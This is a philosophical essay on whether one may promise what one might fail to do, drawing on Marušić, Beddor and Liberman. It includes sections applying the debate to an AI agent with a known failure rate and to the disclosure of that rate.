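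They also allow an exception for emergencies. If a child will jump from a burning building only if her parent promises to catch her, the parent may promise even against the evidence, because the child will probably die otherwise. The professor has no such excuse, since the student can ask someone else.

### Base rates and evidence about oneself

The statistics about smokers and separated couples are base rates, the share of people in a large group who succeed. A particular person may have better evidence about herself. *The Promising Puzzle* (Brinkerhoff 2021) bases its reply on this point. Brinkerhoff agrees with the evidentialists that promising against the evidence is always morally problematic. But she argues that our evidence often does support the belief that we will do something that we or many others have tried and failed to do. In those cases the promise is permissible. If she is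 right, evidentialism forbids far fewer promises than Marušić feared.

D'Cruz and Kalef similarly say of the wartime promise that the woman may know something about herself or her relationship that sets her apart from the people who fail, or may have an unusually good plan. This evidence counts even if she can't easily explain it to others, though she should watch for wishful thinking.

Such evidence helps more when it is rarer among the people who failed. Suppose 300 people promise to wait, of whom 100 do and 200 don't. Of the 100 who wait, 60 had already been through a long separation with the same partner, as had 20 of the 200 who don't. So 60 of the 80 people with this history wait, and a woman who has it can put her chance of waiting at 75%, compared with a base rate of 33%.

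Now suppose she cites how much she loves him. Say 95 of the 100 people who wait felt as strongly when they promised, but so did 190 of the 200 who don't wait. Then 95 of the 285 people with this feeling wait, which is still 33%. So her love isn't evidence that she will wait, though it may be a good reason to.

Brinkerhoff's reply doesn't cover the case Marušić describes, because Marušić stipulates that the smoker has no evidence that distinguishes him from others. Her answer is that this smoker shouldn't promise to quit. That verdict is stern, but less troubling if few people are in his position. Evidence about oneself can also suggest worse odds than the base rate. If most professors at a university write 90% of the reviews they promise, a professor who has written three of her last ten promised reviews can't use their average to predict whether she will write the next one.

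### May an agent take its own wrongdoing as given?

Actualists tell the professor to decline because she wouldn't write the review. To follow this reasoning herself, she has to predict her own free choices, which on Marušić's view comes close to bad faith. Louise (2009), in *I won't do it! Self-prediction, moral obligation and moral deliberation*, separates the question of whether predicted wrongdoing affects what an agent objectively ought to do from the question of whether the agent may use the prediction when she deliberates. Someone could accept that the professor ought to decline and still object to her reaching that conclusion by predicting her own failure. Louise argues that predicted wrongdoing does affect what the agent ought to do, and that she may use the prediction in deliberation, but only under certain conditions.

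Baker considers the charge that people who predict their own behaviour deny their freedom. He rejects it because we predict other people's free choices all the time. He knows his wife will say no if he suggests going out tonight, but he doesn't think she is unable to say yes. He takes more seriously the worry that an agent who predicts her own failings is treating her future self as a different person. Even so, he thinks people have only imperfect control over what they will do later, so someone who decides today to resist a temptation can't reason as if she had already resisted it.

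Baker tentatively favours a picture of agency on which self-control is an imperfect skill, like throwing darts. A darts player is completely free to aim carefully, but not to hit the bull's-eye. Similarly, the professor would be free to start the review and to use every method she knows for keeping at it, which would give her some chance of finishing. On this picture, writing the review isn't entirely up to her, so Marušić's argument doesn't apply, because he assumes that continuing to try is always within a person's power. Baker's alternative fits the experience of people who repeatedly lose their resolve. But he acknowledges that if a weak-willed person is never completely free to resist temptation, we have to reconsider what she is obliged to do and when we can fairly blame her.

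Some decision theorists, including Isaac Levi (*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*) and Wolfgang Spohn, hold that people can't assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* explains that Levi and Spohn connect probabilities with betting. Suppose someone offers the professor a bet that she will accept the student's request. She can win by accepting, so her willingness to bet depends on how much she wants to accept and how much she would win, and doesn't show how likely she thought she was to accept. The paper also reports their argument that such probabilities would be useless to someone making the choice. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, denies that it is irrational to have them.

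The professor doesn't need to resolve this dispute. To choose today between accepting and declining, she needs to estimate how likely she is to write the review next week. Levi's argument would rule out that estimate only if she could also settle today whether she will write the review. Securitists think a weak-willed professor can't settle this in advance, and if she can't, she can treat next week's choice as something to predict.

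### Unreliability and difficulty

*Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi 2026) starts from cases in which people predict that they will do the right thing. Suppose a woman trusts the judgment of her best friend, who is sure that the woman will decide to adopt a child. The woman now believes that she will adopt, but she hasn't decided to, because she doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. Her confidence doesn't prevent her from working through the decision. In another case, someone agrees to testify partly because she is sure that she will tell the truth when the time comes. If she may use that prediction as a reason, then using predictions about oneself can't be wrong in general.

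Hieronymi thinks the professor's trouble is that what she predicts she will do differs from what she would have herself do. Hieronymi also disagrees with Marušić's proposal to treat the professor's record as evidence of difficulty. Writing the review might be the easiest course if the professor could count on herself to do it, but she can't. Ideally, she would find a way to change this, for example by betting a friend that she will finish. If she can't find a way, Hieronymi thinks she should decline. Simply resolving harder would be irresponsible, because the student would bear the risk.

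Hieronymi accuses people of bad faith only when they pretend that a prediction can replace a decision. The professor doesn't do this if she says, "I probably wouldn't write it, that would be my own fault, and so I'm declining."

People can still misuse predictions about themselves. In *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), White accepts that imperfect people have a responsibility to manage their failings, but proposes that they may not use their expected wrongdoing to justify taking benefits they would have to give up if they were better people. In an example that Hieronymi takes from him, a friend has told Pierre an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal this one sooner or later, so he reveals it now to impress a popular crowd. In a variant, he reveals it now because he would otherwise reveal it later, when it would hurt his friend far more.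 White objects only to the first version.

This rule lets the professor decline in order to protect the student. But it wouldn't let her break a promise she has already made and go sailing today on the grounds that she would have gone sailing tomorrow anyway. The rule limits what an agent may gain from her own unreliability, so actualists can adopt it to answer part of the complaint that they excuse unreliable people.

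### A failure rate measured over thousands of tasks

Marušić's smoker knows how other people have done at quitting, and the professor has a record of ten reviews. Some agents have far more evidence about themselves. Suppose a developer tests an AI system on 4,000 similar tasks and the system fails 400. If these tasks are a random sample of those it will face, its failure rate is within about one percentage point of 10%. Should the system promise to complete the next task, and believe that it will?

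Whether the promise can be sincere depends partly on how the agent fails. Suppose it keeps working on every task but sometimes misreads a document or miscalculates. Then success isn't up to the agent by Marušić's own test, because it can fail while still trying. Marušić says the same about Donald Davidson's example of a man who is trying to make ten carbon copies at once and doesn't know whether he is pressing hard enough. The man can't seriously decide, or sincerely promise, that he will make ten copies in one attempt. An agent that fails in this way should treat a 10% failure rate as a forecast, like the chance of losing the marathon lottery.

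Marušić's argument could apply if the agent fails only because it stops early, for instance by skipping the last checks on a long document. But its record then also shows how often it stops early after committing itself to finish. The agent can't say that the statistics describe other people, and it can't point to a firm commitment this time if it was equally committed in the 400 cases where it failed.

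More detailed evidence may still help the agent, as Brinkerhoff's reply suggests. Suppose that 3,200 of its 4,000 tasks were short and it failed 64 of them, while the other 800 were long and it failed 336. Its failure rate is 2% on short tasks and 42% on long ones. It then has good evidence that it will complete a short task, and an evidentialist might let it promise to complete one. The overall failure rate of 10% would be far too optimistic for a long task.

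Repetition is also a problem for Marušić's view. Someone who makes one wedding vow can believe that she will keep it without contradicting anything else she believes about her own promises. An agent that makes 1,000 promises with a 10% failure rate would have to believe each time that it will keep the promise, while also expecting to break about 100 of them. Marušić's argument is most persuasive for rare, important commitments that nobody else could take on. Routine tasks seldom give an agent such strong reasons, and someone else can often do them.

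The objection about reliance also becomes stronger as the record grows. The woman whose partner is going to war can only guess at her chances, but an agent with 4,000 recorded attempts can tell anyone thinking of relying on it how often it has succeeded. If it makes a plain promise without disclosing this, it can't defend itself by saying the task was important.

Marušić is still right that a forecast doesn't replace the decision to keep going. An agent that has promised to do a task and is tempted to drop it halfway can't justify quitting by pointing out that it fails one task in ten anyway. Pierre reasons this way in the first version of his story.

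## How sure must a promisor be, and does the cause of the doubt matter?

Evidentialists hold that a significant chance of failure makes a promise irresponsible, but they don't say how large a chance is significant. In *Moorean Promises*, Beddor proposes a stricter rule, the knowledge norm of promising, which says that you should promise to do something only if you know you will do it. A professor who writes 95% of the reviews she promises might satisfy an evidentialist, but she presumably doesn't know that she will write the next one. Liberman is more lenient about some doubts and just as strict about others, depending on whether the promisor doubts her circumstances or herself.

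### The knowledge norm

Suppose a neighbour says, "I promise to walk your dog, but I don't know whether I will." Both halves could be true, since people often do things they didn't know they would do, yet the sentence sounds absurd. Beddor calls such promises "Moorean" after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who noticed the same absurdity in statements like "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do." According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, Moore thought people who assert something imply that they know it. Timothy Williamson later proposed that people must assert only what they know, and Beddor extends this rule to promises.

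On Beddor's account, the neighbour breaks a rule whether or not he knows that he will walk the dog. If he knows, he says something false when he adds that he doesn't. If he doesn't know, he shouldn't have promised. Speakers of Vietnamese, Afrikaans, Serbian, Mandarin and Japanese told Beddor that the equivalent sentences sound just as bad in their languages, so the problem isn't a quirk of the English verb.

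The norm applies at the moment of promising, so someone can promise to attend a recital and decide to go in the same act. A promise that breaks the norm is improper but not void.

The idea that a promise expresses an intention doesn't explain why "I promise to write the review, but I don't know whether I'll manage it" sounds absurd, because the sentence sounds fine with "intend" in place of "promise".

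People also give their ignorance as a reason for not promising. In February 1973, the North Vietnamese negotiator Lê Đức Thọ pressed Henry Kissinger to promise that the Americans would remove landmines faster. Kissinger answered, "I can't promise what I don't know." He may only have wanted to avoid a commitment, but his excuse would work only if listeners accepted ignorance as a reason not to promise. If promising required only a high degree of confidence, it is hard to see why ignorance would be a good enough reason to refuse.

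Another piece of evidence is the question "How do you know?" If a soldier promises to be home by Christmas, his wife can ask how he knows, and he can't sensibly reply that he never said he knew and only promised. But if a professor orders her students to hand in their papers by five and one of them asks how she knows that they will, she can reply that she never said she did.

Marušić objects that if he promised his wife to run twice a week, she wouldn't ask how he knows that he will. Beddor answers that the question would be odd only because the answer is obvious: Marušić will try, and he knows that he will succeed if he tries. But people who make such promises often fail because they stop trying. If Marušić had twice given up running before, his wife could reasonably ask how he knew that he would keep it up this time.

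Beddor's last piece of linguistic evidence involves a lethal lottery, in which contestants put their names in a hat and the one whose name is drawn dies. A contestant tells her family, "I promise I won't win." They could fairly object that she is in no position to promise that. According to Beddor, this is because she doesn't know that she won't win, however good her odds are.

A rival explanation is that she has no control over the draw. Liberman (2021), in *For Better or for Worse*, argues that people may promise only what they reasonably believe they can control. A person can promise a friend to bring an umbrella tomorrow, but not to stop the rain. Beddor prefers the knowledge norm because it accounts for all the evidence at once, whereas a rule about control doesn't explain why the neighbour's promise to walk the dog sounds absurd. This is a good argument for the norm as a whole, but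 the lethal lottery doesn't show that a tiny chance of failure rules out a promise to do something within the promisor's control.

### The argument from reliance

Beddor also argues from the purpose of promises. A promise normally entitles the promisee to rely on it. According to a prominent view in epistemology, people may rely on a claim only if they know it. For example, a doctor is negligent if he uses a needle without knowing that it is safe. If this view is right, a promise serves its purpose only if it enables the promisee to know that the promisor will perform. And people can usually learn something from a speaker only if the speaker knows it. If a man promises a friend a toaster without knowing whether he can afford one, she can't come to know from his promise that she will get it. So a promisor normally has to know that she will perform.

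The argument's weak point is its claim that people may rely only on what they know. Someone who takes an umbrella because there is a 70% chance of rain acts sensibly, even though she doesn't know that it will rain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that defenders of the claim reply that she relies on her knowledge that rain is 70% likely. By the same reasoning, a student could rely on knowing that the professor writes 95% of her reviews. The professor would then need to know, and tell the student, only how likely she is to write this one. So the argument supports disclosing the odds at least as much as it supports refusing to promise.

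The norm would also help to explain why promises bind. One explanation is that breaking a promise is wrong because it disappoints the promisee's expectations. This may be circular, since she may expect the promisor to keep the promise only because she thinks the promisor is obliged to. Beddor points out that people are normally entitled to expect speakers to follow the rules of conversation. If one rule is that promisors must know they will keep their promises, the promisee can expect the promisor to keep this one without first assuming an obligation. But she can lose this entitlement. A student who has seen the professor break three promises has little reason to think the professor knows she will keep the next.

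### Excuses and two weaker norms

The obvious objection is that the norm demands too much. Suppose a woman promises to attend a friend's recital, and kidnappers seize her on the way. Nobody can know something that turns out to be false, so she didn't know she would attend, and therefore broke the norm. Yet she seems to have done nothing wrong by promising.

Beddor answers that she broke the norm blamelessly. A driver whose speedometer malfunctions may go slightly over the limit, and we excuse him because he reasonably believed that he was obeying it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics have attacked this kind of answer, when applied to assertion, for multiplying the senses in which an act can be proper. For anyone who isn't convinced, Beddor offers two weaker norms:

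- One should promise to do something only if one reasonably believes that one knows one will do it.
- One should promise to do something only if one knows that one will do it unless one has an excuse.

The woman's promise satisfies both norms. She reasonably believed she knew she would attend, and since a kidnapping is an excuse, she did know she would attend unless excused. The second norm is sometimes more permissive. Suppose a man offers to collect a friend from the airport, expecting her to decline because she thinks he drives badly. He doesn't believe he will collect her, so on a simple reading the first norm forbids his promise. The second allows it, because if she declines he has an excuse for not going. Beddor doesn't choose between the original norm and its variants, but thinks the second norm is probably too weak.

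Beddor also stresses that the knowledge norm is a rule of conversation, not of morality, and that people can have good reasons to break it. Someone offered a million dollars to say that it will rain tomorrow has an excellent reason to say so, even if she doesn't know that it will. Likewise, Marušić's smoker may have good reason to promise his family that he will quit, because the promise makes success a little more likely. On Beddor's view, his promise is defective but may still be the right one to make. So even if the professor doesn't know that she will write the review, it doesn't follow that she ought not to promise it. The defect matters morally because the student may take the promise as a sign that the professor knows.

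### An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks

Suppose an agent knows that it fails at random on one task in 10,000, and someone asks it to promise to complete the next one. Williamson's standard lottery example has the same odds. A ticket has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning, yet it seems wrong to say flatly before the draw that it will lose, because nobody knows that it will. Turri and Friedman tested whether most people share this judgment. They found that people deny that a ticket holder knows from the odds alone that she has lost, but accept that she knows once she has seen the winning numbers on the news.

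If the ticket holder doesn't know that she will lose, the agent apparently doesn't know that it will succeed, so the knowledge norm forbids the promise. A norm that required reasonable belief instead of knowledge would also forbid it, because the agent can see that it doesn't know. A lower failure rate wouldn't help, since the same argument applies to a lottery with a million tickets. It seems the agent could promise something outright only if its failure rate were zero.

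That is hard to accept, because people make promises with much worse odds of keeping them. Liberman cites estimates that between 30% and 50% of American marriages end in divorce, yet couples routinely promise to stay together for life. Perhaps many of them shouldn't, but someone who promises to meet a friend for lunch next week could fall ill or have an accident, and her chance of missing lunch is surely greater than 1 in 10,000. If the agent may not promise, it seems that the person meeting her friend may not either.

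*Knowledge and Objective Chance*, by Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio, points out that, on the prevailing view, almost every claim about the future has some chance of being false. If knowledge required a zero chance of error, we would therefore know almost nothing about the future, which they think we should conclude only as a last resort. Williamson likewise says in *Reply to John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio* that, by ordinary standards, people know many things about the future despite a small chance of error. So if people can't know that a lottery ticket will lose, the small chance of winning can't be the only reason.

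Adler's *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio* (2005) offers an explanation based on two factory inspectors. Exactly one widget in every thousand is defective. One inspector plays video games and stamps every widget "OK", so he is right 999 times in 1,000. The other checks each widget carefully with a detector but makes three mistakes in 1,000, because of human slips and disturbances that nobody has traced. Adler argues that the careful inspector, despite making more mistakes, can know that a widget is sound and the lazy one can't. The lazy inspector's method guarantees an error, whereas hers doesn't, and her mistakes come from interference with her method rather than from the method itself.

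If the agent resembles the careful inspector, its known failure rate needn't stop it from knowing that it will complete the next task. Nothing guarantees that it will ever fail, and if its errors are independent, it has about a 37% chance of completing 10,000 tasks in a row. But the lack of a guaranteed failure can't be all that separates the inspector from someone holding a lottery ticket. If each ticket has its own separate 1 in 10,000 chance, there may be no winner, yet a ticket holder still doesn't seem to know that she will lose. The inspector also has evidence about the particular widget in front of her. The agent would need similar evidence about this particular task, perhaps from having read the instructions and worked out how to follow them.

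Martin Smith's *What Else Justification Could Be* explains more precisely why some possible errors don't prevent knowledge. In his example, a random number generator sets a computer's background to blue 999,999 times in a million and to red once. The owner switches the computer on and leaves the room. A visitor who knows nothing about the generator walks in and sees a blue screen. The visitor is justified in believing that the screen is blue, but the owner is justified in believing only that it very probably is, even though eyesight misleads people more than once in a million. An error by the visitor would need an explanation, such as a hallucination or coloured light in the room, but an error by the owner would not, because the red number could simply have come up.

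On Smith's view, evidence justifies a belief if the belief would normally be true given that evidence, meaning that its being false would need a special explanation. Two agents with the same failure rate can therefore differ in what they are justified in believing. An agent that fails only when something disrupts it, such as a power cut or a damaged file, can be justified in believing that it will succeed, and may know it. Another agent chooses its output partly at random, and one choice in 10,000 is bad. Its failures need no special explanation, so it is in the same position as the computer's owner, and the lottery argument still applies to it.

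Smith's theory is about justified belief rather than promising, and it would be a poor guide for a promisee. Suppose the first agent fails on one task in 20 because of a power cut or a damaged file, while the second still makes a bad random choice on one in 10,000. On that theory, only the first could be justified in believing outright that it will succeed, but a student who needed a review would do far better to ask the second.

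### A standard that rises with the stakes

Another solution is to let the required certainty depend on the stakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several views of this kind. Some philosophers hold that a person may act on anything she knows, so if the stakes are too high for her to act on something, she doesn't know it. Keith DeRose thinks that the word "know" expresses a stricter standard in some conversations than in others. Sanford Goldberg keeps the meaning of "know" fixed but suggests that speakers sometimes need less than knowledge and sometimes more, depending on what everyone in the conversation can see the listeners need.

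On any of these views, the agent could promise to translate a restaurant menu but perhaps not to calculate a drug dose. It would make one mistake in 10,000 at either task. A menu error might lead someone to order the wrong soup, but a dosing error might kill a patient, and a pharmacist could easily have caught it. Expected-value thresholds lead to the same conclusion, for much the same reason.

This approach also explains part of the lottery evidence. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone holding a ticket in a 10,000-ticket lottery with a $5,000 prize. She would be foolish to sell it for a penny on the grounds that it will lose, because it is worth 50 cents on average. Her tiny chance of winning matters to that decision, whereas the agent's tiny chance of failure hardly matters to a diner choosing between soups.

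But people hesitate to say that a ticket will lose even when nobody wants to buy it. And if the agent says "I promise to translate the menu, but there's a 1 in 10,000 chance that I won't", the promise sounds at least pedantic, and Beddor would call it defective. Adler's discussion of another case suggests an answer. People will happily say that their friend Jim will be in Tallahassee on Monday, but hesitate to say that he won't have a heart attack first, although he could hardly be there if he did. Adler thinks mentioning the heart attack draws attention to a possibility that their evidence about Jim's health had already dealt with. The agent's remark about its failure rate might similarly make a risk sound more important than it is.

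*New Rules for Promissory Fraud* (Klass and Ayres, 2006) suggests a far lower standard for fraud cases, in which courts would normally take a promisor to be saying that she is at least 50% likely to perform. That may be a sensible test for fraud, but a professor with a 51% chance of writing the review would still mislead a student who took her promise to settle the matter.

A standard that varies with the stakes is the best of these options, because it depends on what the promisee could lose. The promisor has to estimate that loss and may get it wrong. Liberman lists factors for her to consider: how much the promisee is relying on her, whether the promisee has already spent money or done their part of a bargain, how close the two of them are, and how solemn the promise is. But Liberman applies this standard only to a promisor's doubts about herself.

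### Four conditions and two farms

Liberman's *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty* sets out four conditions that a promise must meet to be permissible as a promise:

1. What the promisor promises, and the means she plans to use, must be morally permissible.
2. The promise must not deceive the promisee.
3. The promisor must make it in good faith, with a commitment strong enough to survive temptation. Someone who promises to come to a party but would skip it for a better one fails this condition.
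4. The promisor must have a realistic view of her own abilities. A teacher can realistically promise to grade ten papers in a day, but not 100.

Uncertain promises can easily meet the first condition. They can also meet the second if the promisee already knows about the uncertainty or the promisor tells her about it. Liberman argues that whether they can meet the other two depends on what causes the uncertainty.

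Liberman's main example is a farmer, MacDonald, who promises to give his daughter the farm within a few years. In one version, they both know that the government might seize the land for a highway before then. MacDonald's uncertainty is external, because it concerns circumstances outside his control. He can be fully committed to handing over the farm, and he isn't overestimating himself. If the government takes the land, he has an excuse for not giving it to her. Liberman thinks it is permissible for him to make this promise.

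In the other version, nobody wants to build a highway. MacDonald's friends think farming is men's work and mock him for choosing his daughter over his son. He knows he is susceptible to peer pressure and may well give in. This uncertainty is internal, because it concerns his own resolve. Giving in wouldn't excuse him, so he foresees that he may break a promise he is still obliged to keep.

Liberman argues that he can't meet both of the last two conditions. His worry suggests that he isn't committed enough, since a more determined man wouldn't be so afraid of his friends' jokes. If he is fully committed despite his doubts, his commitment is unrealistic. She compares him to Odysseus, who wanted to avoid the sirens but knew that his resolve would fail when he heard them sing. Odysseus couldn't realistically promise his crew that he would resist, so he had them tie him to the mast.

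The first half of this argument is sometimes convincing. In Liberman's paper on weddings, Jill is about to promise to stay with Jackie for life, but suspects she would leave if a more prestigious university in a remote place offered her a job. Her doubt does suggest that she isn't fully committed to the marriage. But a recovering alcoholic may fear a relapse precisely because he is determined to stay sober. The second half of the argument doesn't fit him either. If he estimates that he has a 10% chance of failing, he may be realistic. Liberman finds a tension between commitment and doubt, but the alcoholic can feel both without overestimating himself.

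Liberman's distinction also seems to matter less to the daughter than to MacDonald. If the chance of losing the farm is 20% in both versions, she has the same need for a backup plan. But although MacDonald can't stop the highway, he could transfer the farm to her today, before his friends wear him down. If he mentions the highway, he is warning her about a risk, but if he mentions his friends, she can reasonably ask him to stand up to them.

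Liberman recommends this kind of precaution to anyone who doubts her own resolve. She describes Carmen Trutanich, who ran for city attorney of Los Angeles in 2008. Trutanich promised to serve out the term without seeking higher office, and pledged to buy a full-page newspaper advertisement reading "I AM A LIAR" if he broke that promise. He ran for district attorney in 2012 and lost, but never bought the advertisement. Liberman suggests he should have paid the newspaper in advance and told it to print the advertisement if he ran for higher office.

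She doesn't require promisors to be certain even about themselves. A confident driver may promise to collect someone from the airport despite an extremely small chance that the traffic will make her a nervous wreck. So an agent whose only doubt was a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing its resolve could presumably make an ordinary promise, though perhaps not a very important one.

### The delayed flight

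Beddor argues that external uncertainty can also make a promise objectionable. In his counterexample, Jesse is flying home and should land at five. He has read that his airline's flights are often late, and he has no reason to think his will be an exception. His mother wants to know when he will arrive so that she can plan. Delays are outside Jesse's control, but Beddor thinks he shouldn't promise to arrive by five. He should promise to take a flight that is due at five, and add that he can't guarantee it will be on time. If Jesse says that he promises to arrive by five but that he doesn't know he will, his promise sounds as bad as the neighbour's. Beddor would see much less wrong with promising to arrive by five if Jesse had no reason to expect a delay.

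The case isn't quite parallel to MacDonald's, because his daughter knows about the highway, while Jesse's mother may not know about the airline's delays. If Jesse doesn't mention them, Liberman would also object to his promise, because it would be deceptive. To test Liberman's view, we have to suppose that Jesse's mother has read the same news. She and Jesse would then probably both understand "I promise to be there by five" to mean "unless the flight is late". Beddor's second weaker norm allows this promise if a late flight counts as an excuse, but Beddor still finds it defective.

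That norm also implies Liberman's verdicts on the two farms. If only the highway is in doubt, MacDonald knows that he will hand over the farm unless he has an excuse. If he may give in to his friends, he doesn't know this, because giving in is no excuse.

| The promise | Knowledge norm | Reasonable belief that one knows | Knowledge that one will do it unless excused | Liberman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
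| To attend a recital, before an unforeseeable kidnapping | Breaks it, but blamelessly | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| To hand over a farm that the government may seize | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the daughter knows of the risk |
| To arrive by five on an airline that is often late | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed if his mother knows of the risk |
| To hand over a farm despite a weakness for peer pressure | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

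Jesse's case does reveal a gap in the two permissive views, which set no limit on how likely an excuse may be. If nine flights in ten were late, Jesse would still know that he would arrive by five unless he had an excuse, and he could still be fully committed to catching the plane. But a promise to arrive by five would be almost useless to his mother, even if she knew the odds. When someone will make plans around a promise, the size of an external risk matters as well as its source.

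### Random errors in a machine

A machine that makes random errors doesn't fit either of Liberman's descriptions. Suppose it promises to check a table of 500 figures and misreads one. It wasn't tempted to stop early, so it didn't fail through weakness of will. Nor did anything outside it interfere, as the highway might interfere with MacDonald's plans.

For such cases, Liberman classifies doubts about one's own physical or mental capabilities as internal or external "depending on whether these capabilities are within one's control." A candidate who loses her voice before a speech has an excuse because she can't control the loss, even though the trouble is in her own throat. So the fact that an error happens inside the machine doesn't settle whether the doubt it causes is internal or external.

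By this test, there is a good case for calling random errors external. Once the machine is working as carefully as it can, no further effort or resolve would prevent the misreading. Its doubt is therefore no evidence of how committed it is, whereas MacDonald's fear of his friends may be strong evidence of how committed he is. The machine can also estimate its chances realistically from its record. Adler's account of the careful inspector supports this classification, because he treats her occasional slips as noise interfering with her method. This support is weaker if the machine chooses its output partly at random, since the randomness is then part of its method.

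The case for calling them internal starts from Liberman's treatment of skill. She says a new driver who doubts her ability to find her way around a crowded airport is internally uncertain, even if she is determined to get there. Presumably this is because she could practise, study the route or leave early. The machine may have similar options, such as reading each figure twice or working more slowly. If it could have caught the error by checking and didn't, the error wasn't just bad luck. And the person who asked for the table would be less willing to accept "I misread it" as an excuse than "the power failed".

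Each argument holds for some of the errors. Suppose the machine makes 10 errors in 100,000 tasks when it works through each one once, and a second reading would catch nine of them. If it promises a correct table without intending to read it twice, nine-tenths of its risk is within its control and counts as internal. If it always reads twice, only one error in 100,000 tasks remains, and that risk is external. How the errors divide between the two kinds depends on which checks the machine can carry out. If it would misread the same figures the same way the second time, a second reading catches nothing, and all ten errors are outside its control.

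Whether the cause of the doubt is internal or external also depends on who makes the promise. The same errors can be external for the machine, which may have no way to improve its own design, but internal for the company that built it, which may be able to. If the company promises customers correct tables, its doubt is partly about its own diligence, because it could spend another month on testing.

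The candidate who loses her voice can telephone the organisers, and Jesse can tell his mother that the plane is late. But a machine that misreads a figure usually doesn't notice, even when the cause is outside its control. It hands over the table as if it were correct, so the promisee has no chance to switch to another plan. An unnoticed error can therefore do more harm than an obvious failure that happens just as often.

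Classifying an error as external shows only that the machine can promise in good faith. A machine that failed at random on 40% of its tasks, despite every available check, could be as committed as one that failed once in 10,000. It could also truthfully say that it knew it would succeed unless a random error occurred. If such an error counted as an excuse, Beddor's second weaker norm would let it promise anything. The person waiting for the table needs to know how often those errors happen.

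## Do hedged, conditional and "I'll try" promises solve the problem?

Someone who may fail can put her doubt into the promise instead of choosing between a plain yes and a refusal. With the values used earlier, this was better than a plain promise unless the professor was more than 95% likely to write the review, but only if the student took the hedge as a warning and found a second reader. Whether she would do so depends on the wording. These are the main alternatives, with a plain promise for comparison:

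| What the professor says | What she commits herself to | When she breaks the promise | What the student may rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I promise to write it" | The review | She writes nothing and has no excuse | Getting the review |
| "I promise to try" | A reasonable effort | She makes no reasonable effort | An effort, which may fail |
| "I promise to write it unless I'm ill" | The review, if she is well | She is well and writes nothing | Getting the review if the professor stays well |
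| "I promise to write it, but I missed three of my last ten" | The review | She writes nothing and has no excuse | A claim to the review, and roughly a 70% chance of getting it |
| "I promise to write nine in ten of the reviews students ask me for" | A total over many reviews | She writes fewer than nine in ten | Good odds, but not this particular review |

### Promising to try

Marušić, in a passage D'Cruz and Kalef quote, argues that promises to try face a dilemma. The woman whose partner is leaving for a war could promise to try to wait for him. If she can keep this promise only by resisting temptation, she has the same evidence that she will break it as she has for a plain promise to wait. If she can give in to temptation and still keep it, she has committed herself to too little. A promise to wait unless she hears that he has died would still go against the evidence that she won't wait,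 and a promise to wait unless she meets someone else would be worth very little to him.

The professor has the same problem if she promises only to try. If trying means staying at her desk when she would rather go sailing, her record is evidence that she won't try. If it only means starting with good intentions, she can go sailing on the second day and still keep her promise.

Marušić also thinks that promises to try can be deceptive. In the interview with Marshall, he says it makes sense to promise only to try to meet someone at two o'clock if your train may be late. But nothing can prevent a person from being faithful, and they fail only if they stop trying. Someone who promises to try to be faithful might as well add that any infidelity will be unwilling. In *What's wrong with promising to try?*, Marušić (2017) concludes that it is always wrong to promise only to try when an act is entirely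 up to us, because we would be passing off a possible choice as bad luck. He thinks it is often wrong in other cases too. In an example that *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty* takes from him, a guest promises to try to come to a party without saying what would keep her away, and so reserves the right not to come.

D'Cruz and Kalef reply that people often have a good reason to promise only to try. Suppose a friend is going to meet you at the railway station. If an earthquake destroys the road, it doesn't matter whether he promised to come or only to try, because nobody would hold him to either promise. But if he has an old car that often won't start, you could fairly rebuke him for promising outright. If he promises only to try, he warns you to have another way home.

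In another of their cases, the daughter of an Olympic luger begs her mother to promise to win a gold medal. The mother will do everything she can, but she can't control the other competitors, so she promises to try. The obstacle can also be internal. People don't directly control their anger, so if a friend who has broken your favourite teapot begs you not to be furious, you can reasonably promise only to try.

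Marušić could probably accept all of these promises, because none of the results is entirely up to the promisor. A child in a confessional is a harder case for him. She considers promising never to lie again, doubts that she can responsibly do so, and promises to try instead. Whether she lies is up to her, yet D'Cruz and Kalef find her sincere. She can be deeply committed to telling the truth and also know that lies slip out when people are careless.

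They contrast her with a car salesman who takes a small deposit on Friday from a buyer who will bring the rest on Monday. The salesman won't promise to hold the car until then, but promises to try. It takes little effort not to sell a car to somebody else, so by saying "try" he suggests an obstacle that probably doesn't exist, when he really means that the buyer should hurry.

Marušić's charge fits the salesman but not the child. One way to distinguish such cases is to ask whether the promisor could openly say what might stop her. The child could tell the priest that she sometimes lies before she has thought about it. If the salesman said "unless someone offers me more", the buyer would want his deposit back. A professor who knows that she usually misses reviews because she goes sailing, and promises to try without saying so, is more like the salesman.

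D'Cruz and Kalef also answer the dilemma. A reviewer asked them about people who may fail even to try, for instance because of severe depression. They reply that such people may still be able to promise to try, because this promise doesn't normally invite much reliance. A professor who doubts her own effort could therefore make the promise without doing much harm. But then the student can't count on the effort either, and learns only that the professor may not try.

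D'Cruz and Kalef acknowledge a reason for wanting more than a promise to try. It is hard to know whether one has tried one's hardest, so a person who fails can too easily tell herself that she did. If she has made a plain promise, she knows that she will be in the wrong if she fails through lack of willpower, and this may help her keep it.

### How much trying is enough

The philosopher Alexander Pruss argues on his blog that a promise to try isn't simply a promise whose content is an act of trying. Suppose he promises to try to call you tomorrow and then calls you by accident. On a literal reading of the promise, he hasn't yet tried, so he would have a reason to call again on purpose, which is silly. Or suppose he promises to try to email you a paper. He sees a notice that a temporary problem stopped the message but is now fixed, with an option to send it. If he clicks "No" because he has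 already tried, he has behaved badly. Pruss concedes that a defender of the literal reading could explain these cases, but he thinks they point to a different account.

On his account, a promise to try gives the promisor exactly the same reason to act as a plain promise. The two differ in the assurance she gives and in what she owes if she fails. If she makes a plain promise, she tells the promisee that she will do the thing, and she owes an apology or compensation if she doesn't, even if she wasn't to blame. If she promises to try, she tells him only that she will make a reasonable effort, and she owes these only if she doesn't make that effort.

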